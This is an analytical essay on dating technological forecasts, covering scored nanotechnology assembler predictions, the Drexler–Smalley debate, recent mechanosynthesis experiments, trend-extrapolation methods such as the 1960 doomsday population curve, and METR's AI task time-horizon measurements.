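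Greenblatt's 2026 post uses a threshold of this kind from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. AI reaches *parity* in a field when an organisation would lose less by firing all the people who work in it than by going back to the AI of 2020. There would be a first year in which the AI was worth more than the people, even if AI took over their tasks one at a time and people were still useful afterwards. Greenblatt gave AI research a 30 percent chance of reaching parity by the end of 2028. He gave 26 percent for full automation, where firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5 percent.

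No company is likely to fire all its researchers to test whether AI has reached parity, so somebody would have to estimate when it did. The error in that date depends on how fast AI's share of the value is rising. If the share rises by 2 percentage points a year and the estimate of it could be off by 5 points either way, the date could be off by two and a half years. If the share rises by 20 points a year, the same error shifts the date by only three months. A soft takeoff would therefore be harder to date than a hard one, even if everyone agreed on the threshold, but an error of two or three years matters little in a forecast that covers half a century.

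## Nanotechnology: the dated forecasts and what became of them

Molecular nanotechnology is a good field for checking dated forecasts. People began publishing them in the early 1990s, and most of the dates have passed without anyone building a general-purpose assembler.

### Possible, but when?

Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* mainly to show what future technology could do. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him (2015), he tried to estimate the boundary between what will probably be possible one day and what won't. He later called this kind of work "exploratory engineering". In a passage quoted in Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, he says it explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and not "the time-bound consequences of human actions". Exploratory engineering can't predict when the first assembler will be built, because that depends on human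 actions.

Drexler's model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket has to gain about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. If its exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, it has to start out about 23 times as heavy as it finishes, so engineers planned rockets that drop their empty stages. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) explains that engineers who studied the matter were confident of orbital flight before anyone had the skills to build the vehicle. The first satellite went up in 1957. Tsiolkovsky had published the correct equation for this weight ratio in 1903, but he couldn't have used it to work out whether to expect a satellite in 1920 or 2020.

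Marvin Minsky wrote in his foreword to Drexler's book that dates are hard to predict because anyone who could see in detail which approaches would work could probably develop the technology much sooner. Finding out which approaches work is often what takes the time.

Many critics accepted at least a weak form of the claim that Drexler's nanotechnology was possible. Time's *The Engines of Creation* reported that even sceptics admitted that nothing in his idea violates the laws of physics. But a project can be consistent with physics and still be impractical, as a bridge across the Atlantic would be.

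### Drexler's own dates

Drexler sometimes gave dates. In 1992 he told a US Senate hearing that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. Someone could say that about an event they gave a 20 percent chance, so he wasn't clearly wrong when 2007 passed without such applications.

In *Wired* in 1993 he wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". The full statement, in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, is about devices shrinking to the size of molecules, so that a million supercomputers of the time could fit in a pocket. It does not give a date for an assembler. In June 1993 the world's fastest supercomputer did about 60 billion calculations a second, so a million of them would have done 60 quadrillion. The fastest machine of 2015, which filled a hall, did about 34 quadrillion.

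*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a LessWrong post, says that Drexler predicted in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers would arrive within 30 years, or by 2016. James Lewis, writing for the Foresight Institute in 2018, recalled a general reluctance to give dates after the book came out. Lewis thought the clearest statement from the decade after publication was a pair of 1994 estimates that Drexler called "conservative". The estimates were 20 years for people planning to benefit from nanotechnology and 10 years for people worried that a competitor would get it first.

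One person can hold both estimates, as two points on the same probability distribution. Suppose Drexler gave nanotechnology a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2004, 50 percent by 2009 and 90 percent by 2014. Someone counting on nanotechnology to cure an illness should use 2014, because relying on a cure that doesn't come would be bad. A defence ministry should use 2004, because if preparing costs $1 billion and being caught unprepared costs $20 billion, it should prepare as soon as the chance of a rival getting there first exceeds 5 percent.

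With these made-up numbers, Drexler would have given a 90 percent chance that no such device would arrive by 2004, so its absence then barely counts against him. Its absence in 2014 counts more, because he would have given that only a 10 percent chance. Lewis, writing more than 23 years after the estimates, saw no sign that anyone was close to perfecting one.

### Five dates in Wired

In 1995 *Wired* published five people's dates for the molecular assembler.

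| Panellist | Date |
|---|---|
| Richard Smalley | 2000 |
| Robert Birge | 2005 |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2010 |
| Eric Drexler | 2015 |
| Donald Brenner | 2025 |
| Average | 2011 |

All five dates have passed. They are all multiples of five, so the panellists were probably giving rough guesses, and a miss of two or three years either way wouldn't have meant much.

The 25-year spread is harder to excuse, because Smalley expected the assembler in 5 years and Brenner in 30 in answer to the same question in the same year. They may have disagreed about how fast the work would go, but they may also have had different devices in mind. The average forecast, 2011, is useful only if all five meant roughly the same device.

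Smalley's date is the strangest, because he later became the best-known opponent of Drexler's assembler and argued that it was impossible. Perhaps in 1995 he was thinking of something much simpler. If he meant a device that moves single atoms around on a surface, it already existed, since IBM's researchers had spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms a few years earlier. Or he may have changed his mind. He attended the Foresight Institute's conferences in 1995 and 1997, according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), and still credited Drexler's books with "a tremendous effect on the field". We can't tell which explanation is right, because he gave a date without defining what he was predicting.

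### A timeline from someone who thought timelines impossible

Chris Phoenix (2002), in *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*, defined an assembler as a programmable, self-copying factory that works with atomic precision. He wrote that it was "impossible to give a sensible timeline" for developing one, because too many things could cause delays, many of them unrelated to technology. He still ended the essay by estimating that an assembler might take less than ten years, would likely take fifteen, and would almost certainly arrive within thirty.

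Phoenix started from a design by Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and colleague of Drexler's, for a simple assembler that would work with hydrocarbons. If nothing was fundamentally wrong with it, he thought four steps remained:

1. Refine Merkle's design, or find a better one.
2. Solve all the sub-problems.
3. Put the best solutions together and test them.
4. Use the first crude assembler to build a more useful one.

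The second step contains nearly all the uncertainty, and Phoenix didn't say how many sub-problems there were. He thought 10,000 or more researchers could finish it in a few years by trying many solutions to each problem at once. That would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Suppose there are 30 sub-problems, and researchers try three independent approaches to each, with a 60 percent chance that any one approach works. Each sub-problem then has a 94 percent chance of being solved, but the chance of solving all 30 is only 14 percent.

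His dates depend mostly on who pays.

| Who builds it | What he assumed | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A government | A few billion dollars and a project like the one that built the atomic bomb | 5 to 8 years |
| A company | A $100 million project that is reasonably sure to succeed in under three years | 10 years for the technology to mature, then 5 for someone to make the business case |
| A small team | Other fields produce the necessary tools as a side effect | 30 years, "forty at the most" |

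Phoenix could call a timeline impossible and still write one because he made three conditional forecasts, one for each route. To combine them into a single timeline, he needed the probability of each route, which was the political question he had said nobody could answer.

His final timeline is also slightly shorter than his own reasoning supports. The company starts its project only after fifteen years and may take up to three more to build the assembler, which would then arrive by about 2020, not 2017. In his summary, he calls arrival within thirty years almost certain and leaves out the small team's forty-year limit.

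No government is known to have started such a project, so his shortest estimate remains untested. The ten years he gave the company have passed, though he admitted to pulling that figure "out of the air". His thirty-year estimate runs until 2032.

Suppose Phoenix's words meant a 60 percent chance of an assembler by 2017 and a 95 percent chance by 2032, with the chance rising evenly in between. He would then have given about an 81 percent chance of one by now, and a 19 percent chance of there being none. A sceptic who gave a 5 percent chance of one by now would have given a 95 percent chance of there being none, so the delay favours the sceptic's forecast over Phoenix's by a factor of five. It makes more sense to give up Phoenix's distribution than to keep it and rule out only the years that have passed, which would now imply a 74 percent chance of an assembler by 2032.

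Phoenix made a smaller forecast that is easier to score. In July 2002 scientists announced that they had made a polio virus from scratch, and he expected the first bacterium built from scratch within four years. Craig Venter's team didn't announce a bacterium with a synthetic genome until 2010, and they had put that genome into an existing cell. The work took at least twice as long as Phoenix expected, even though researchers had plenty of money and motivation.

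### Twenty years away

In a 1993 interview for *Wired*, Merkle had told Charles Platt that with the right decisions there could be real results in "maybe twenty years' time" (Platt, 1993, *Nanotech*). He and Drexler were using a computer to design a robot arm of about four million atoms. The smallest control devices at the time were still 1,000 times too big to handle single atoms in three dimensions.

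Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, a few years before superhuman AI. He expected manufacturers to use it widely in the late 2020s, so that part of his forecast has a few years left. Philip Ball's *Techno-pipe dreams* quotes Kurzweil's claim that devices in the 2020s would make "almost any physical product" from cheap raw materials and information.

In 2013 the British science historian James Burke imagined people receiving kits for a "nano-fabricator" from 2040. Each machine could copy itself, so everyone would have one by 2042. Two years is plausible for self-copying machines, since one machine would become more than eight billion after 33 doublings of about three weeks each. The basis for putting the first kits 27 years away is much less clear.

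| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Drexler | Major applications | 2007 | 15 |
| 1993 | Merkle | Real results | 2013 | 20 |
| 1994 | Drexler | Nanotechnology, if planning to benefit | 2014 | 20 |
| 1995 | Wired panel | Molecular assembler (average) | 2011 | 16 |
| 2002 | Phoenix | Assembler ("likely") | 2017 | 15 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Full molecular nanotechnology | 2025 | 20 |
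| 2013 | Burke | First fabricator kits | 2040 | 27 |

Lewis wondered whether this kind of manufacturing always seems about 20 years away. If progress had kept pace with the forecasts, the number of years in the last column would have fallen by one each year. But in the 20 years from Merkle's forecast to Burke's, the expected date moved back by 27 years. The comparison is rough, since different people were forecasting different events, but the expected date got no nearer between 1992 and 2013.

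### Forecasts that avoid a date

In 2006 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the federal nanotechnology programme and also considered molecular manufacturing. Drexler was pleased with the result. By his account, the committee examined his technical book *Nanosystems* and found that properties such as error rates and speed of operation "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". It called for funding experiments that could link such models to reality.

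That is a fair judgment about what is possible, and it also explains why nobody could give a date. A machine that misplaces one atom in a trillion needs a very different amount of further work from one that misplaces one in a hundred. Without a way to predict the error rate, nobody can say how long the work will take.

An essay on Metaculus says that no serious researchers are pursuing nanorobots with atomically precise parts. Its forecasting questions are about a cancer treatment instead of the assembler. In this treatment, tiny gold-coated glass spheres stick to tumour cells and heat up under a laser. The essay assigns probabilities of 70 and 95 percent to its two questions about the treatment. These questions are much better for scoring forecasts, but their answers wouldn't tell us when anyone will build an assembler.

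In a more recent estimate covering the larger technology, a researcher with a relevant PhD and about nine months of full-time work on the subject gave a 1 to 2 percent chance that "advanced nanotechnology" would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first. The definition is nearly operational, since it requires a kilogram of machinery to make roughly a kilogram of complex products within three days, for $1,000 or less. It doesn't require the machinery to be rigid or to work like Drexler's.

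The same researcher added about 3 percent for the chance that nanotechnology arrives by 2040 with the help of AI. This is the product of a 16 percent chance of transformative AI by then, a 50 percent chance that the nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40 percent chance that AI would deliver it in time. Assuming it is feasible, the researcher's median date for its arrival was 2110. The researcher warned that all these numbers were "very made up".

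The researcher also guessed that the field had come perhaps 10 percent of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take another 315 years, so even this cautious forecast, with a median of 2110, assumes that progress will speed up more than threefold. That assumption may be reasonable.

### Smalley's fingers

Smalley's claim that assemblers are impossible amounts to a forecast that the probability of their arrival is zero for every date. No number of years without an assembler can prove the claim, though a single working one would refute it.

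He gave two main reasons. The "fat fingers" problem is that an assembler's manipulators would be made of atoms too, and so would be too bulky to control all the atoms in a reaction. The "sticky fingers" problem is that atoms would bond to the manipulator and could not be released in the right place.

In their 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that assemblers didn't need such fingers, since enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without them by bringing the right reactive parts together. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and asked how a machine that relied on them could make things that living cells can't, such as a silicon crystal. Drexler said he was proposing dry machinery that would position molecules mechanically, without enzymes.

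Drexler thought afterwards that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. According to the Metaculus essay, both finger problems are still unresolved. In 2003 neither side could point to an experiment that did what Drexler described, but one now comes fairly close.

### What people can build in 2026

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them, which shows where the atoms are. Researchers can also use the needle to push atoms around, but they rarely know exactly how the atoms at its tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes a way around this problem, which is to put a flat silicon chip where the needle would be and scatter tall molecules of a known design on the surface opposite. Each upright molecule acts as a needle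 that images the chip, and can also serve as a tool by reacting with it.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used such molecules to place carbon atoms in pairs. Each molecule stands on three legs and holds two carbon atoms at the top, under a protective iodine atom. The procedure goes like this:

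1. Knock two hydrogen atoms off the coated silicon chip, leaving two reactive spots.
2. Remove the iodine from a tool molecule, away from the building site.
3. Line the tool up with the two spots and switch off the voltage.
4. Bring chip and tool together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking a picture after each step, until a bond forms.
5. Pull back. The tool's hold on the carbon breaks, and the pair stays on the chip.

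Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also added pairs to carbon already there to make chains of four atoms. The table shows how often each step worked in a sequence that ends with two such chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a pair | 184 of 197 | 93 percent |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97 percent |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92 percent |
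| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84 percent |

Multiplying the rates gives a 70 percent chance of completing all four steps without a mistake and so placing eight carbon atoms correctly. A larger structure needs more steps, and at 93 percent per step, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is less than one in a thousand.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports how the sticky fingers problem affected the same tool on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. By the paper's calculation, breaking the tool's bond to the carbon takes 5.213 electronvolts and breaking the carbon's bond to the silicon takes 5.184, so the two bonds are almost equally strong. Often neither broke, and the tool tore a silicon atom out of the chip instead.

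Blue and colleagues then replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon with another carbon atom, which binds more strongly (5.488 electronvolts), and gave the molecule shorter legs. The new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, though with a sample that size the true failure rate could still be around 2 percent. Smalley was right that stickiness was a problem, but chemists could choose how sticky the tool was and use it to remove atoms as well as place them. The futurist blog Future Timeline (2026) says the carbon-placing method gets round the old objection to assemblers, but the method does so only for two carbon atoms at a time on one kind of surface.

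The equipment is still very far from an assembler, and nothing the researchers have built can build anything else. They placed carbon in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, though removing silicon also worked at 77. Each tool molecule delivers one pair of carbon atoms and must then be replaced with a fresh one.

Building Merkle and Drexler's robot arm would mean placing four million atoms, or two million pairs. To have an even chance of placing them all without an error, the failure rate would have to be about one in three million, and at present it is about one in fifteen. Machines that tolerate or correct mistakes could work with a higher failure rate. Blue and colleagues took a small step towards correction by removing stray silicon atoms that one of their operations had left behind.

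Merkle co-authored both papers, 33 years after he said "maybe twenty". In 1993 he told Platt that using the microscopes of the time to manipulate molecules was "like trying to build a wristwatch with a sharpened stick". The tool is now much better, but both papers come from one company, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, so it would be good to see another laboratory use it.

### Why the dates were wrong

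In *The slow road to digital matter*, written twenty years after Kurzweil's book, the physicist Richard Jones considers three explanations for nanotechnology's slow progress. Politics may have held it back, its advocates may have underestimated the practical difficulties, or they may have started from the wrong idea. Another possible explanation is that the meaning of the word "nanotechnology" changed.

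The meaning of "nanotechnology" changed. Edge complains that people now use the word for what is essentially small-particle chemistry, in products from sunscreen to car polish. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* distinguishes Drexler's "radical" version from the incremental and evolutionary kinds that were already leading to products. Drexler's own target changed too. By 2006 he thought the tiny self-copying machines of *Engines of Creation* were needlessly complicated, and he preferred a factory that would sit on a desk.

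Differing definitions can explain why people disagree about whether a forecast came true. Anyone who predicted "nanotechnology by 2015" can claim to have been right because some sunscreens contain nanoparticles. But definitions can't explain why there is no assembler, because nobody has one by either of Drexler's descriptions, the self-copying machine or the desktop factory. This explanation is therefore the easiest to separate from the others, since we only have to fix the definition and check whether anything meets it.

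Drexler's own explanation is mostly political. He says that the organisers of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar programme that began in 2001, spent nothing on molecular manufacturing because they were embarrassed by stories about runaway nanobots. The LessWrong post argues more broadly that Drexler had assumed at least one government could still run something like the Manhattan Project, but that the United States lost that ability around 1970. Private investors wouldn't fill the gap, because the research might take 10 to 20 years and competitors could copy the results.

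Jones doesn't find the political explanation convincing. He argues that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a scientific career, and that the arguments of the early 2000s were mostly American. If molecular nanotechnology were easy, he would expect someone in China to have done it by now. Drexler joked in 1998 that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he had never applied for one.

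But nobody has tried it on the scale Phoenix had in mind. The researcher who gave the 1-to-2-percent figure guessed that the world spent between $10 million and $100 million a year on work fairly well aimed at advanced nanotechnology. At $100 million a year, spending $3 billion would take 30 years. Phoenix also wanted 10,000 researchers, while the second Ottawa paper has 58 authors.

A commenter under the LessWrong post, who did a PhD with scanning tunnelling microscopes, described two practical difficulties. Even in a vacuum so good that a gas molecule hits any given spot less than once a week, dirt will cover about 1 percent of a very reactive surface in 1 percent of a week, which is less than two hours. Drexler's assembler was supposed to take longer than that, nearly three hours, to make a kilogram of product. The commenter added that random heat motion would sometimes make a molecular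 ratchet, a part meant to turn only one way, run backwards.

Another commenter replied that these were engineering problems with engineering solutions, and that if each step of the ratchet uses 20 times the typical thermal energy, the chance of it slipping back is "basically 0". The chance is about one in 500 million (e⁻²⁰) per step, so a ratchet that takes a million steps a second would slip about every eight minutes, which is a lot for a machine with billions of ratchets. With 40 times the thermal energy, it would slip about once in 7,500 years, but it would use twice as much energy and produce more waste heat.

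This is a good reply about ratchets, but it doesn't solve the problem of cleaning the surface. The same commenter also noticed that the argument is so hard to settle because researchers would struggle to control a handful of atoms whether their tools were crude or the whole idea was hopeless.

The failed forecasts don't show whether lack of money or physical difficulty kept assemblers from being built, because either could explain why nobody has one by 2026. The two causes are also connected, since funders are less willing to pay for something that chemists tell them won't work.

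Better evidence comes from researchers who, during the same decades, made progress at the molecular scale by copying biology. Jones points to Ben Feringa's molecular motors, which won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2016, and to Ned Seeman's work on folding DNA into designed shapes. The particles that carry messenger RNA in covid vaccines assemble themselves. The inside of a cell is wet, sticky and in constant random motion. Jones thinks Drexler went wrong by taking biology as proof that molecular machines can work while designing his own like miniature factory equipment.

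The statistician Cosma Shalizi came to a similar view, although *Engines of Creation* had persuaded him when he read it around 1990. In July 2026 he wrote in his notes on nanotechnology that even people whom Drexler inspired had ended up working on things that were more "wet, stochastic and dirty". This counts against a purely political explanation, since they had no prejudice against the idea. It isn't decisive, because biological methods also led to useful products sooner and were easier to fund.

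The Ottawa results count against Smalley's most absolute claim, because they show that a mechanical tool can make and break chosen bonds at chosen places. They don't yet count much against Jones, whose doubts are about whole machines. The commenter with the microscope called building structures of more than 200 atoms one atom at a time a dead end, which suggests that size is the next thing to test. If the Ottawa group gets from 18 carbon atoms to several hundred with a few dozen more staff, lack of money will look like a better explanation for the missed dates than physical difficulty. If the group is still at 18 after ten years with a generous budget, physical difficulty will look like the better explanation.

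Any new forecast also depends on which explanation one accepts. Jones thinks that if politics had been the only obstacle, powerful AI might plausibly develop molecular nanotechnology fast, but if the designs rest on the wrong lessons from biology, it isn't clear that AI would help. The estimate for 2040 gave transformative AI a 16 percent chance of arriving by then. Raising that to 60 percent and changing nothing else increases the chance of AI-assisted nanotechnology by 2040 from 3 percent to 12 percent. Someone who agrees with Jones might lower the 40 percent chance that AI would develop the technology in time, though probably not to zero, since an AI could abandon the gears and work with proteins.

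## Dating by extrapolating trends

Most people who dated the assembler were guessing how long it would take to do something nobody had done before. Trend extrapolation starts from a quantity that people have already measured. The forecaster fits a curve to its past values, decides what level the quantity must reach for the event to happen, and reads off the date. If the quantity doubles at a steady pace, then

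waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

Suppose solar panels supply 2 percent of a country's electricity and their share doubles every three years. They will supply 32 percent after 12 years and 64 percent after 15. Growth must then slow, because another doubling would bring the share to 128 percent. Choosing a threshold twice as high adds only one doubling time to the wait. A mistake about the doubling time usually matters more. If it is six years instead of three, the wait is twice as long.

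### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil's *law of accelerating returns* is the claim that each advance in technology helps people make the next one, so progress speeds up exponentially. He bases his dates mainly on the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he traces this number through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

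He estimated that imitating what a human brain does takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much by 2025, or by about 2020 with some shortcuts such as special-purpose chips. Fast hardware isn't intelligent by itself, so he also needed software. He expected scientists to get it by working out how each region of the brain operates, and to have good models by the mid-2020s. A machine could then pass for human in conversation by 2029. That date is therefore partly a forecast about brain research, and the price of computing is poor evidence for it. (Today's chatbots learned mostly from text, so conversation turned out not to need a model of the brain.)

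Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by multiplying the computing power a dollar would buy by the world's yearly spending on computers. He projected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as ten billion human brains. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it would add a billion times that amount every year. Kurzweil considered this change profound enough to call the Singularity. But by his own figures, a single year's new computers would match all human brains in the early 2030s. Anyone who thinks that is the important threshold should use the same curve to date the Singularity more than ten years earlier.

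The curve is also steeper than an ordinary exponential. Going from 10¹⁶ in 2025 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 33 doublings, or one about every seven months. When he wrote, Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to keep shrinking, as it had during the twentieth century. If it had stayed at one year from 2025 onwards, the date would be 2058, and at two years it would be 2091.

Hardware is already behind his schedule. A graphics card that sold for $2,000 in 2025 did about 10¹⁴ standard calculations per second, so $1,000 bought about 1/200 of the computing power he had projected. If we count the much less precise calculations that AI models can use, it bought about a sixth.

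### How wrong trends usually are

Kurzweil gave a single year for the Singularity. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the costs of technologies from transistors to beer to work out how wide a range a forecast should give when it extrapolates a trend.

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks add up. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 10 percent dearer this year, the model expects them to stay 10 percent dearer than they would otherwise have been, instead of returning to the old line. In the simplest version, the expected size of the forecast error is

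(error ÷ *K*)² = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

Here τ is the forecast horizon in years, *m* is the number of past yearly changes used, and *K* is the size of a typical year's shock. The term τ comes from future shocks. The term τ²/*m* comes from misjudging the slope, which matters more the further ahead the line extends. The table gives the typical error in multiples of *K*.

| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 33 past changes |
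|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

To test this, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of past years for 53 technologies, using only data from before the years being forecast. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A corrected version of the formula fits well.

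They then used the corrected version to forecast the price of solar modules, which had been falling by about 10 percent a year, with a typical shock of 15 percent. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt. We can calculate from their equation that the price had about a one-in-six chance of halving by 2016, an even chance by 2020 and a five-in-six chance by 2030. So even with 33 years of data, the range spans 14 years for an event only seven years away. The range extends further on the late side because a longer wait allows more shocks. The price actually fell faster than the central forecast, to well below half its 2013 level by 2020.

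Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improve fastest also have the largest shocks, or departures from trend, so a fast trend can still be unsteady. A typical shock equals about half a year of progress for transistors, a year for DNA sequencing and a year and a half for solar modules.

The test slightly favored the method because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no significant improvement over the whole period. These included nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, forecasts made more than 11 years ahead tended to slightly overestimate progress.

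### Friday 13 November 2026

A forecaster extrapolating an exponential curve has to choose a threshold, because the curve never reaches infinity. A *hyperbolic* curve reaches infinity at a date determined by the fit. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

In ordinary exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage each year however large it is. That is often too optimistic for animals, because crowding makes them compete for food. The three engineers suggested that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population can organise itself better against hunger and disease, so its percentage growth rises as it gets larger. Their fitted equation was

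population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Under this equation, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. With 100 years left, the population doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12 and a half, and becomes infinite at the end of the 100 years. The 0.87 in the equation corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday.

The paper gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way, and said the population would approach infinity only if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Science News left both the margin and the condition out of its 1960 headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*.

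The date has now passed. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the formula looked too cautious. In 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was still ahead of schedule, as the mathematician Brad Willms pointed out (Willms, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*). But percentage growth had peaked in the 1960s. In 1980 the formula required growth of 2.1 percent a year, and the actual rate was about 1.8. By 2000 it required 3.7 percent, and the actual rate was about 1.4. Anyone comparing growth rates could have seen the formula failing about fifteen years before the population totals showed it.

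The trend broke because families had fewer children. Richer and better-organised societies did keep more people alive, as von Foerster and colleagues expected, but they didn't turn the extra resources into ever larger families. The paper had recommended a "peoplo-stat" to hold the average family to just above two children. The world average has since fallen from about five to a little over two, mostly without any such control. Their forecast was conditional, and it was never fully tested because the condition failed.

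They had also argued that the forecast was fairly safe because it extended the record by only 4 percent. That is true in years, but doublings matter more for a growing population. The 1,958 years of data contained fewer than five doublings, while the equation implied infinitely many in the next 69 years.

### Later dates for infinity

In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted similar curves to population, economic output and stock indices, and found that the curves became infinite at a common date of 2052, give or take ten years. They took this date to be the centre of an abrupt change to a new way of growing, or of not growing, and did not expect the quantities themselves to become infinite. They thought the change had already begun, because population growth had been slowing since about 1970.

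David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Open Philanthropy, 2020) fitted a model with random shocks to 12,000 years of world output, so it gives a probability for each date instead of a single curve. Its median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman thought infinite output was impossible but warned against dismissing the result. He thought it suggested that the world economy is unstable over long periods and might explode again, with AI as the most likely cause, or collapse.

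The date depends on the data as well as the curve. Hanson's growth modes fit a few separate exponentials to much the same history, and exponentials never reach infinity. A date a few decades away also implies a particular growth rate today. On the simplest hyperbolic curve, annual growth equals one divided by the number of years left, so infinite output in 2047 requires growth of nearly 5 percent in 2026 and 10 percent in 2037. The world economy is growing at about 3 percent. Roodman's model is more flexible, but recent growth was also slower than it predicted.

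People who still take these curves seriously mostly argue, as Davidson does, that AI could restart the old feedback loop between people and ideas. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as turning money into researchers. This is a reasonable argument for a future acceleration, but it doesn't support the old dates, because the new curve would start when AI began doing the research.

### How long a task AI can do

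The most closely watched trend in AI is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures it. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve predicts the system will succeed half the time is its *50 percent time horizon*. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes much sooner.

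*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, but 89 days since 2024.

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. A task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours, is about 14 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach it. That would take about 11 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and about 25 months if it doubles every 196 days.

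The starting point is uncertain too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | April 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | June 2026 | October 2026 |

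The dates cover more than two years, even though everyone agrees on the quantity, the type of curve and the threshold.

Choosing between the two doubling times is hard even for specialists. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, but she raised the figure in case the faster pace was real. She put the chance that it would be below 40 hours at 80 percent. Opus 4.6 then more than doubled the previous record of about five hours in two and a half months, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low.

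The measurements have been checked several times. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised some recent horizons by up to about a quarter, equal to about a month's growth at the faster rate. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That would shift the date when the horizon reaches a working month by about three and a half months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

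The statistician William Fithian found a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for an AI system than tasks that take two minutes. Fithian concludes that advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than advancing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier advance around 2023 and 2024, so part of their rapid growth in that period may have required little improvement in ability. If so, anyone fitting a line through those years would predict too early a date for AI systems to manage the longer tasks.

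The biggest difficulty is that METR ran out of long tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and a working month is 167 hours. If a model had reached that length on schedule, METR's tests at the time could not have shown it. In November, METR added tasks that take people far longer, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

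### Will the trend last?

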